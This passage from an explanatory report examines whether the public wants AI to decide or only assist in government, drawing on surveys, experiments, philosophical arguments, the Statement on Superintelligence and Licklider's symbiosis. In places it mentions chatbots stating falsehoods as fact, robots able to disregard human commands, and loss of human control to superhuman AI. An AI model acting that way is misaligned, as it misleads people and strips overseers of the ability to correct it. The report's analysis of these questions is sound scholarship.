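
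In the human version, people do most of the work, slowly or inconsistently, and with some mistakes. In the benefits version, an AI system does some or all of it faster and more consistently. The other three versions repeat these benefits and add a paragraph about one risk. The risk is that the state can no longer manage without the AI (dependency), that citizens can hardly challenge its decisions (contestability), or that nobody knows how it reaches them (assessability).

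After each scenario, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7. The control scale combined two statements, one of which was that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
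| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Participants trusted the government more when AI made it efficient, but they also felt less in control. Adding a risk lowered trust by more than the benefits had raised it, and increased the sense of losing control by about 0.9 points compared with the version with only benefits.

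Participants also said whether the government should use more AI, less AI or about the same. Among those who read about the risks, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less. The totals in the paper imply that only about one in five wanted less after the other two versions. The share wanting more AI was 45.4% after the human version and 23% after the benefits version. People who read the benefits version had just read about an AI tax office, so they already had some of the AI they wanted, and the lower figure doesn't mean that the benefits put them off.

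In the benefits version of the bail scenario, the AI only calculates a risk score to inform the court's decision, which makes it the closest of the three scenarios to assistance. Even so, the sense of losing control rose by 0.43 points, compared with 0.35 for tax and 0.23 for welfare. These differences could be due to chance, but formally keeping a human in charge did not clearly protect people's sense of control.

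Wuttke and colleagues describe a danger of "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works and later lose legitimacy as citizens learn what they have given up. The experiment supports one part of this account, that people react badly when they read about the risks, but it didn't follow anyone over time. It also described the risks in strong terms. One tax scenario uses the phrases "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" and "anonymous machine", and participants then rated a statement about "anonymous forces". No version described human officials whom citizens could neither understand nor challenge, so we can't tell how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to unaccountable power in general.

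The experiment also can't show which risk matters most. In a pre-test with 301 other people, each risk paragraph made participants more likely to say that the government depended on AI, that its decisions were hard to scrutinise and that citizens couldn't challenge them. Someone who reads that officials no longer check the AI's work will naturally infer the other risks. The effect on trust was weaker for welfare, where two of the three falls could be due to chance, but the effects on perceived control were clear in all three scenarios.

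### Would people still have grounds to object to a safe and accurate AI?

Suppose the city's budget program pursues exactly the goals residents gave it, can't be hacked, and forecasts better than any human. Some arguments against giving it the final say would no longer apply, but others still would.

An argument from error has three premises:

1. An AI with the final say may make serious mistakes or pursue goals that people don't share.
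2. Because no human can overrule it, nobody could correct it.
3. Nobody should hold a power that may do serious harm and that others can't correct.

Many people have seen AI make mistakes. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 53.3% of respondents had come across hallucinations, false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. City councils make serious mistakes too, as supporters of AI rule can point out, but voters can remove a council, and councils' mistakes differ from city to city. If many cities use the same AI program, they may all make the same mistake in the same year.

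The argument from error fails if the program is safe and accurate, because its first premise is then false. But people could still doubt whether anyone can know that it is. Ten good budgets are weak evidence that the program would produce a good eleventh in a financial crisis unlike any in its record, and under full delegation residents would find out too late to act. The argument therefore justifies waiting for proof, as about a third of Americans wanted for superhuman AI, but not refusing forever.

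A different argument concerns accountability:

1. Whoever holds power over people should answer for its use, by giving reasons and by facing consequences for bad decisions.
2. AI can't face consequences in the relevant sense, since a fine or a public disgrace means nothing to it.
3. The people around it can't fairly answer for decisions that they neither made nor could prevent.

If the premises hold, nobody is responsible for what the AI does, a situation the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The obvious reply rejects the third premise. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and a city could make the vendor pay for the program's. Albania's decree took a step in this direction by making the prime minister responsible for the virtual minister.

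Liability rules work well for compensating people. If the program overcharges a resident, she gets her money back and may not care who pays. It is harder for the law to assign blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A councillor who had to resign over a budget she could not change would be an example.

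The accountability argument is weaker when a program is safe and accurate, because there are few mistakes to punish anyone for. But even a correct decision can close a library, and the people who used it can reasonably ask why the city closed theirs and not another. A program that gives reasons they can check and dispute meets most of the demand in the first premise, but the objection still applies to a program that produces only a list of closures, even a good one.

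#### Danaher on rule by algorithm

The argument from self-rule is the one that a better machine does least to answer. The philosopher John Danaher gives a version of it in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if the people it binds can take part in it and understand it.
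2. As governments rely more on algorithms, people can take less part in public decisions and understand less of them.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of government.

Danaher is concerned about decision-making systems whose reasoning people can't follow, even when nobody is hiding anything. He separates this from the worry that governments and companies collect data in secret. He considers resisting such systems, but this would mean giving up their benefits, including decisions that may be better and fairer. He also considers ways of living with them, such as human review, enhancing human abilities and partnerships between individuals and algorithms, but doubts that any of these would be enough.

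The second premise is no weaker if the budget program is safe and accurate. It may even be stronger, since residents have less to add to a program that is always right, and a program that reasons far beyond human ability is harder to follow. Opponents of the argument have to dispute the first premise, and they have a good case against its strictest reading. Few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates and almost none take part, yet most accept the result. If the premise applied to every decision, hardly any modern government would be legitimate.

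Danaher's defenders can apply the premise to the system as a whole. Citizens don't set interest rates, but economists outside the central bank can follow its reasoning and explain it to them, and parliament can change its instructions. The same standard would let a city delegate its budget to an AI if residents could understand what they had delegated and take it back. It would rule out AI dominance, because no group of humans would then understand enough to change the instructions.

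A deeper disagreement is about why people should take part in public decisions. Some think participation matters because it leads to better decisions, since people know their own needs and officials don't. A perfect AI would make that reason obsolete. Others think governing themselves is part of what makes people's lives their own. Similarly, a forty-year-old woman whose mother chooses her job, home and friends, always correctly, might be better off in every measurable way and still have a complaint. People who think a town's budget is like those choices will reject even a flawless program for setting it, but anyone who thinks the budget is more like the timing of traffic lights won't see what residents have lost.

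Some evidence suggests that the public cares about this kind of loss. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 62% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH. That was nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. But losing an ability differs from losing a right, and someone could worry about losing the ability only because they expect AI to decide badly. In Germany, König found less support for replacing politicians with AI among people who saw democracy as an open contest between competing views, which fits the argument from self-rule better than the poll result does.

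### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

People may also reject machine decisions without thinking of any of these arguments. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, such as whether to grant parole or launch a strike that may kill civilians. Participants judged it less acceptable for a machine to make these decisions than for a human.

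Participants' aversion to machines making decisions persisted even when the decision turned out well, so fear of bad results can't explain all of it. Bigman and Gray attribute it partly to a belief that machines lack a complete mind. Participants saw machines as less able than humans to think and especially to feel, and these perceptions statistically accounted for part of the aversion. This evidence is correlational, so people may instead dislike the idea of a machine deciding and then describe the machine as mindless to justify their dislike.

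The researchers tried three remedies: limiting the machine to advice, making it seem more capable of feeling, and making it seem more expert. Some showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. Surveys that ask people to assume that an AI is more accurate lead to a similar conclusion.

In an experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine* (2018), Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl let participants choose either a human or a machine to perform a task with real consequences for another person. Participants were reluctant to choose the machine, and observers judged those who chose it more harshly. Neither trust in the machine nor beliefs about its usefulness explained these results.

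Studies of chatbots complicate this account. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 Americans moral judgements written by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, without revealing which was which. Participants rated the model's answers as better on most measures, including trustworthiness. A year later, researchers including Gray himself found that Americans rated ethical advice from a later OpenAI model slightly above advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. People who believe that a machine can't reason about morality should have rated its answers poorly, at least when they didn't know the source.

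A resident can admire an AI program's explanation of why the library should close and still deny that the program has the right to close it. In *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian* (2025), Simon Myers and Jim Everett told participants whether a moral adviser was human or artificial, and participants trusted the artificial one less. People therefore seem to object more to the source of the advice than to its quality. Bigman and Gray offer one explanation, which is that people see AI as lacking a mind. Their theory predicts that the aversion will fade if people come to see AI as conscious, but nobody has yet tested this over the years such a change would take.

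### Threat to human identity and status

People may also oppose AI authority because it threatens their sense of what makes humans special. If reasoning and judgement are what raise humans above animals and tools, a machine that is better at both lowers humans' standing, even if it governs well. This could help explain why more Americans would forbid superhuman AI outright than would forbid expert-level AI.

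Jakub Złotowski and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Can We Control It?* (2017). They showed participants videos of robots that were either autonomous, and so able to disregard human commands, or not. Those who saw the autonomous robots perceived a greater threat both to human jobs, safety and resources and to human identity and uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and more strongly opposed research on them.

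Both kinds of threat rose together, so the study can't show how much of the opposition came from a sense of threatened identity and how much from worries about safety and work. The effect it found on policy views may also not carry over to AI. In the 2026 experiments by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening but didn't change which policies people supported.

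Armin Granulo and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019 that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but would rather be replaced by a robot themselves. Losing their own job to a machine threatened their self-worth less, apparently because people compare themselves with other people and not with software. Being outranked by AI may therefore hurt a person's pride less than being outranked by a human rival. A councillor might find the budget program demeaning to humans and still prefer its budget to one written by the colleague who defeated her for mayor.

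Based on the evidence, identity threat plausibly contributes to opposition, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause. Even if it were, the arguments from accountability and self-rule would be just as strong, because people can be right that they should govern themselves even if pride first led them to oppose AI authority.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, three days after publishing its poll, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

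The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work helped make modern AI possible, as well as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people have signed since. The signatures show that opposition crosses political lines, but they don't show how common it is, because signers select themselves.

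The introduction to the statement lists human disempowerment and the loss of freedom, dignity and control alongside extinction. The statement's first condition, scientific consensus on safety, would answer the objection that AI could make mistakes. The second, public support, applies even to a safe superintelligence, so it makes sense only if people are entitled to refuse one. This condition stops short of the strongest case for self-rule because it would let the public give up power permanently if it chose to. The statement has no separate condition for accountability.

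Critics can object that the safety condition is impossible to meet, because scientists cannot test a system that they are forbidden to build. Drug regulators can examine trials of the drug itself, but scientists would have to judge superintelligence from weaker systems that may behave differently. Supporters of the prohibition can answer that this is a reason for caution, and that those who want to build superintelligence should have to prove it is safe.

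The condition of public support also leaves unclear who the public is. A superhuman system built in California would affect people in Lagos and Jakarta, who have no vote there, and American adults answering a poll can't consent on their behalf. Even within the United States, support for the weaker step of slowing AI development is far from unanimous. In September 2026, 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing it would be a good thing and 13% that it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The remaining third were unsure or gave no answer. The statement does not specify how large a majority would count as strong support, or what the minority could do if they still refused.

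## Preference for AI that assists while humans decide

People who oppose letting AI make decisions may still want its help. In surveys that ask about both, AI assistance gets more support than AI decision-making. Support for assistance seems to depend on whom the AI assists. Many people like the idea of AI helping them make up their own minds. They are less enthusiastic about AI advising politicians, and about half want no AI involved when an employer or a parole board is judging someone.

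### Help with making up one's own mind

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries what part AI should play in community decisions. This was the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, in which participants answer questions online, write statements and vote on one another's.

| What participants judged | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | Agree | 36.6% |
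| How they would most like community decisions handled | An AI helps them understand the issues, and they decide | 49.7% |
| | A human decides on their behalf | 8.4% |
| | An AI decides on their behalf | 3.7% |
| What AI should never do, even if it decides more accurately than humans | Set a criminal sentence | 70.6% |
| | Decide the rules everyone lives under | 65.8% |

Ten times as many people thought AI could make better decisions than politicians as wanted it to decide. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32.9% of participants believed AI could do better than politicians but didn't choose to have it decide for them. These answers are compatible because the questions offered different alternatives. The 36.6% who thought AI could do better were comparing it with politicians, whereas participants answering the question about community decisions could also choose to keep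 the decision for themselves. A woman who trusts her own judgement most, AI's next and politicians' least would say AI could do better than politicians and still choose to decide for herself.

Participants were almost as reluctant to let a human decide for them, although that is how representative government works. Of the 12.1% who wanted to hand the decision over, about three in ten chose the AI. The low share choosing the AI, 3.7% of all participants, therefore seems to reflect unwillingness to give up the decision at least as much as an objection to AI. The 49.7% chose an option in which residents make the decision themselves, which few cities let them do, so that figure doesn't measure support for a city council with an AI adviser. Nearly four in ten participants gave none of the three answers in the table.

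In the question about criminal sentences, participants were asked to suppose that AI makes better decisions, which is the first premise of the argument from competence. Most still rejected the conclusion. Some may not have believed the premise, since people don't always accept what they are asked to suppose. But others had a reason that doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. At least 45% of every demographic group endorsed one of the most popular explanations, that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI is not. This is close to the argument from self-rule.

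The Collective Intelligence Project calls AI that decides for people "democratic surrender" and AI that helps them judge for themselves "democratic empowerment". The labels clearly show that it prefers the second, though it concedes that the distinction is not absolute. In this round, 30.6% of participants were comfortable with an AI writing their arguments, 26.6% with an AI representing those arguments, and 9.5% with an AI attending a meeting in their place.

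When choosing between a longer meeting in person and an AI that quickly reaches an answer by applying existing rules, 33.0% preferred the AI. The project counts this as support for assistance, but an AI that reaches the answer itself has made the decision. Willingness to delegate was thus far higher than 3.7% when the rules already existed and the alternative was a long meeting.

Although participants wanted humans to decide, more of them chose help from an AI than from a human in several areas. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% chose AI help and 28.0% chose human help. AI help was also the more common choice for local services, everyday administration and rules for online content. Most participants (77.2%) said they would be likelier to take part in a community decision if an AI-written report explained what it would mean for their household. That is a stated intention, and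 it is easier to say one will attend meetings than to attend them. Nearly half (48.7%) also said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything, and a better report can't solve that problem.

The sample limits what all these figures can show. Participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page. In the ninth round, 67% of them were under 35, and they were disproportionately urban and used to digital technology. Such people probably like AI helpers more than the general public does, so the 49.7% and the 36.6% may both be too high. The 2025 series produced nearly the same figure for AI deciding better, 37%, but both samples came from the same panel, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. The 3.7% is harder to dismiss, because younger people are usually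 the most open to AI rule. The round averaged 16 participants per country, which is too few to show what people in any one country think.

### Advice for members of parliament

In November 2024, TrustTracker, a survey project on political trust, asked people in the UK and Japan about AI in politics. On a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"), respondents rated AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions and, separately, "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analyses these ratings from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents also rated two uses of AI by civil servants, and *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports those ratings for nearly the same people.

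| Use of AI | UK mean | Japan mean |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping members of parliament take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five UK respondents gave AI decision-making the lowest possible rating. Almost half also gave the lowest rating to AI that only helps members of parliament, even though the question said the help would lead to better decisions. The average rating for help was below the midpoint of 3 in both countries. Many British respondents who rated assistance above delegation therefore disliked both. Brunel University of London's press release, *As the UK government expands its use of AI* (2025), says that voters are open to AI helping members of parliament, which is a generous reading of these numbers.

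The gap between helping and deciding was 0.72 points in the UK and 0.27 in Japan. Part of the British aversion may be to the word "robots", which suggests a machine serving as a minister, though the Japanese question also used the word. Both online panels matched the population on age, gender and political orientation, but the analysis excluded the quarter of the UK sample who had skipped a question or answered "don't know", and so left out people without a settled view of AI.

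These surveys suggest that distrust of politicians is not the main reason people support handing decisions to AI. If it were, people with the least trust in government would probably be the most willing to replace politicians with AI. In the UK, Pickering and colleagues found no clear link between trust in government and support for AI taking the decisions. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more favourable. In both countries, people with more trust were also more supportive of AI that helps politicians, perhaps because they expect politicians to use the help well. British graduates were more favourable than others to AI that helps members of parliament and less favourable to AI that replaces them, so education seems to make people distinguish more between the two.

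### Using AI and being judged by it

In the Global Dialogues question, the AI assists the person answering. If its summary of the library plan is wrong, she can check it, ignore it or ask again. A job applicant lacks this protection when an employer consults an AI about him, because the employer decides whether to believe the output and he may never learn what it was.

Although 27% of Americans in a July 2026 Rutgers survey used AI every day, only 34% would let it assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. Fewer would let AI make the final call, and more wanted no AI in such decisions at all.

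Heavy use of AI is weak evidence that people welcome its judgement. Of employed adults, 31% said their job required them to use it, and 48% of daily users were worried about it. Heavy use also did little to improve people's knowledge of AI. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, but they averaged 49% on a test of twelve true-or-false statements, about what they would have scored by guessing.

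At least three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Disclosure has broader support than a ban because it appeals both to people who want to refuse AI evaluation and to people who would accept it if they could challenge the result.

Support for AI assistance was highest in the survey where the AI helps the respondent and lower in those where it helps someone with power over the respondent. This difference does not necessarily explain the gap in support, because the surveys also covered different countries, years and decisions, and the Global Dialogues sample was much younger.

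### Three kinds of legitimacy

Political scientists divide legitimacy into three kinds. *Input legitimacy* comes from citizens taking part and the government responding to what they want. *Throughput legitimacy* comes from the quality of the procedure, including whether it is fair and open. *Output legitimacy* comes from results. Residents who could speak and vote on the city budget have reason to grant it input legitimacy, even if the council then broke its own rules (poor throughput) and the roads stayed full of holes (poor output).

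Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested how AI affects all three. They randomly assigned 572 members of a German volunteer panel to read one of three accounts of how the European Union sets its annual budget. In one, politicians decide, as they do now. In another, an AI system decides alone. In the third, the AI suggests decisions and politicians choose among them. Participants then rated the process and its results. For output, they judged whether the process would achieve the EU's goals and whether they accepted the decision.

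Six years later, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reported a larger experiment on a more realistic case, choosing sites for wind turbines in Germany. The researchers surveyed 1,205 people in July and August 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. In the human version, a council of citizens pre-selects the sites, while in the hybrid version an AI proposes them based on technical and geographical data and local acceptance of turbines. In both versions, officials at the regional authority give final approval.

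The table shows how many points each arrangement with AI scored above or below the human one in the same experiment, on a five-point scale. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| | EU budget: AI alone | EU budget: AI and politicians | Wind turbines: AI and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35 | −0.07* | −0.01* |
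| Output: achieving the goals | −0.22 | −0.08* | +0.01* |
| Output: accepting the decision | −0.35 | +0.03* | −0.06* |

AI alone scored lowest on all three kinds of legitimacy, although the gap between it and the hybrid arrangement on achieving the goals could be due to chance. Participants all saw the same budget but were less willing to accept it when an AI had set it alone, so their judgement of the result depended partly on who had produced it. A government that relies only on good results to win people over may find that people rate those results lower when an AI alone produced them.

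When humans made the final decision, using AI no longer lowered ratings of throughput and output legitimacy, but it still lowered ratings of input legitimacy. That remaining penalty was small and almost identical in the two experiments, at 0.13 and 0.12 on a standardised, correlation-like measure that runs from 0 to 1. The arrangement therefore explained less than 2% of the variation in input legitimacy ratings (the square of the effect). For AI deciding alone, the effect was 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation. The human baseline in the EU experiment was also low, with politicians deciding alone scoring only 1.90 out of 5 for input legitimacy.

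The wind experiment was larger than the EU experiment, so it gives better evidence that hybrid arrangements are rated no worse than human ones on procedure and results. Its 95% confidence interval for the difference in throughput runs from 0.09 points in favour of the hybrid version to 0.11 points in favour of the human one. In the EU experiment, the same difference is uncertain by about 0.2 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest penalty.

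The wind experiment doesn't isolate the effect of AI because its human version had a citizens' council, which German planning authorities don't routinely use and which gives residents an unusually visible role. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the gap in input legitimacy might shrink if the comparison were with ordinary administrative planning. The experiment also had no version in which AI decides alone. Acceptance of the decision depended far more on attitudes to wind turbines, which had a standardised effect of 0.63, than on who picked the sites, which had an effect close to zero.

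Half the participants also read a quotation from Germany's economics minister presenting energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. An emergency might make people more willing to accept help from AI because speed matters more, or less willing because they want a human to be accountable when the stakes are high. Lünich and colleagues found neither effect. But the test was weak, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had begun only five months earlier and even participants who hadn't read the quotation thought national security played some part in the decision. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who now use chatbots daily might answer differently.

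### Who sets the options, who can overrule and who takes the blame

"AI and humans deciding together" can describe arrangements that give humans very different amounts of power. Suppose an AI program drafts a city's budget and the council can only accept or reject it. The council would ideally spend $6 million on libraries and prefers drafts closer to that figure. If rejecting the draft leaves libraries with a legal minimum of $2 million, the council will accept any draft between $2 million and $10 million. A program instructed to save money can then propose $2.1 million and get it, even though no budget passes without the council's vote. If rejection instead keeps last year's $5.5 million, the council will accept only drafts between $5.5 million and $6.5 million. In 1978, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this power to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. The council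 can avoid the problem if it can amend the draft and has staff who can work out an alternative.

People seem to care who draws up the options. Officials made the final decision in both versions of the wind experiment, and only the source of the proposals changed. Input legitimacy was lower when the proposals came from an AI instead of a citizens' council, even though the AI took account of local opinion. Participants apparently didn't think having their views in a dataset was equivalent to having a say.

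The evidence is less clear on whether support depends on humans' power to overrule the AI. Starke and Lünich suggest that participants accepted the hybrid arrangement because politicians could change or reject the AI's suggestions. That is plausible, but the study did not vary how much power politicians had to do so. The TrustTracker surveys used the phrase "AI supporting parliamentarians", which is even less specific. One respondent may have imagined a search engine for old debates, and another a program that tells each member how to vote.

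Blame affects whether humans use the power they have. Pickering and colleagues argue that voters expect a human chain of responsibility in parliament, so that they know whom to hold to account. But a decision-maker who must answer for departing from the AI's advice has a reason to follow it. For example, a councillor might think that her amendment has a 70% chance of improving a budget drafted by an AI. If it works, she earns one unit of credit, and if it fails, she suffers three units of blame for ignoring the AI. Her expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so she leaves the draft alone, even though her change would probably have helped. Holding her responsible for the budget, which was meant to keep her in charge, discourages her from using her own judgement.

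### Does a human who approves everything decide anything?

If officials approve whatever an AI proposes, they have fully delegated the decision to it. This may be worse than delegating openly, because their signatures hide the fact that the AI decided.

From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. It cited lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective as reasons. Poland scrapped the system in 2019.

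Reviewers who approve nearly every decision may still be checking them carefully. Suppose a program decides 1,000 welfare claims and gets 20 wrong. A careful reviewer might catch 15 of the errors and mistakenly overturn 5 correct decisions. She approves 980 claims, and a colleague who reads nothing approves all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only two points, but 10 wrong decisions remain after her review and 20 after his. An agency can tell such reviewers apart by planting errors and counting how many each one catches. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags.

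A veto can also affect decisions when no one uses it. If the vendor knows that the council would reject a budget that closes both libraries, it will adjust the program so that it doesn't propose one, and the council may go years without a veto. The objection therefore applies to a human who would approve anything, but a record of approving everything so far doesn't prove that someone would.

Defenders of human review reply that it can be real if reviewers have the authority to change a decision, enough time to examine it and the training to recognise when it is wrong. For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and that organisations using such systems choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't set a minimum time per decision, and time may be the condition that organisations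 are most tempted to cut. A councillor with two eight-hour days to review 5,000 budget lines has less than 12 seconds for each. Two accountants with a month have about four minutes, but their wages use up some of the money the program was meant to save.

What training can achieve is less clear. Pickering and colleagues note that more sophisticated systems need skilled people to oversee them and carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer uncritically to a machine. The evidence for that bias in government is mixed. In three Dutch experiments published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, including one with civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. But people may follow both too readily. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people accepted more than half of a chatbot's wrong answers even when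 they were paid and given immediate feedback, which officials rarely get.

The legal scholar Ben Green is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Requiring a human reviewer can then make matters worse, because it makes a faulty system look legitimate and shifts the blame onto the reviewer. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for democratic review before they start. People would then decide on the system as a whole rather than on each case, which gives a council more time and lets it consult outside experts. This does less to help a claimant with an unusual case, who needs someone to notice that when the case is decided.

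Lünich and colleagues recommend that governments keep a human veto and scrutiny after the fact. Their experiments also suggest why a government might settle for the appearance of review. Participants were told only that politicians or officials would have the last word, not whether those people had the time or skill to disagree, yet they rated the hybrid procedures about as highly as the human ones. If formal sign-off is enough to win approval, governments have little incentive to fund more thorough review. Researchers could test whether it is enough by telling half of the participants that officials had approved every one of the AI's last 500 proposals.

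## Human-machine symbiosis as a model of the future

People who want AI to assist while humans decide may be thinking only of the near term. Writers who describe the future as a human-machine symbiosis go further, claiming that people and machines will depend on each other and share decisions for a long time. J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who introduced the idea in 1960, thought machines might eventually do most of the thinking alone. Whether the partnership could continue after that depends on what humans can still contribute.

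### Mutualism, commensalism and parasitism

In 1879 the German mycologist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as the living together of unlike organisms. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* (Bosch, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) explains that biologists later classified symbioses by their effect on each partner's fitness, meaning its success in passing on its genes. In *mutualism* both partners gain. In *commensalism* one gains and the other is unaffected, and in *parasitism* one gains at the other's expense, as a tapeworm does in a dog. According to *A Developing Symbiosis*, de Bary used the word "symbiosis" for all three, as did Albert Bernhard Frank, who had introduced it in 1877.

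The same partner can also be both harmful and helpful. Bosch and colleagues give the example of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that raises the risk of ulcers and cancer in the lower stomach but lowers the risk of oesophageal cancer and childhood asthma.

A city's relationship with its budget program could change in a similar way. Suppose the program saves the city $3 million a year and the vendor charges $1 million for it, so both gain. Once the city has dismissed its accountants, the vendor raises the fee to $4 million. The city now loses money every year but can't quickly manage without the program, so the relationship has become parasitic even though the software hasn't changed.

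The word "symbiosis" also doesn't specify who leads. Most reef-building corals have algae living inside them, and the coral provides shelter and the compounds the algae need for photosynthesis. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) cites this as an unequal symbiosis. If a poll asked people whether they wanted "symbiosis with AI", those who imagine humans in charge and those who would like a machine to look after them could both say yes. Even a narrower definition, in which both sides contribute to decisions and depend on each other, leaves open who has the final say.

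### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he hoped to encourage between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, whose larvae depend on the tree for food. He wrote that no such human-computer partnership existed yet.

Computers at the time could only solve problems that somebody had already fully formulated. Licklider wanted them to help people formulate problems as well, and to do so fast enough to be useful. He imagined a commander who formulates a question about a battle, spends the next day with a programmer and waits until the following week for the computer. The battle is over by the time he gets the result, although the calculation itself takes only 47 seconds.

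He contrasted symbiosis with two other arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from an earlier writer, a human supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In a "humanly extended machine", engineers have tried to automate everything, and people do only what the engineers couldn't automate. A welfare official who approves whatever a program proposes is part of a humanly extended machine, even if she is officially the decision-maker.

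In a symbiosis, humans would set the goals, ask the questions, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and look things up. They would also evaluate possible courses of action and do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, though Licklider expected them to remain clearly secondary to humans in these last two areas.

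People would also handle very unlikely situations that nobody had programmed the computer for. Licklider pointed out that the combined chance of such events is often considerable. If a city faces 1,000 independent possible mishaps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 10%.

Parts of his list of human tasks are now out of date. Pattern recognition is one of the things AI does best, and AI systems can propose hypotheses. His view that people would set the goals remains more accurate, but he wrote that they would do so "at least in the early years".

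#### How Licklider spent his working time

Licklider recorded his own work in the spring and summer of 1957 to find out how much a computer could help. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. The experimenters had all measured noise differently, so he spent hours converting their figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that what he chose to study depended to an embarrassing extent on how much clerical work it would need.

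Licklider acknowledged that this was a sample of one, but the figure helps explain why symbiosis is attractive and why it may not last. If a computer had instantly done the preparation that took up 85% of his time, he could have done about 6.7 times as much real thinking in the same hours (1 / 0.15). If it had only halved the preparation time, he could have done about 1.7 times as much (1 / (0.425 + 0.15)). But once preparation takes no time, the human part fills the whole working day, and a faster computer no longer speeds anything up. Anyone who wants more output then has a strong incentive to automate the human part too.

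#### A long interim

Licklider thought human-machine symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technological systems. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration", or thinking, to machines alone, but predicted "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances.

Licklider took his dates from an Air Force study group, which estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500", and that those years should be the most creative and exciting in human history. He therefore treated symbiosis as a temporary stage, although some people cite him in support of a permanent partnership.

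Licklider conceded that machines would come to think better than people, but he did not concede authority to them or discuss who should set the goals once they did. Symbiosis needs an answer to that question if it is to serve as a model for a future with superhuman AI.

### From augmentation to coevolution

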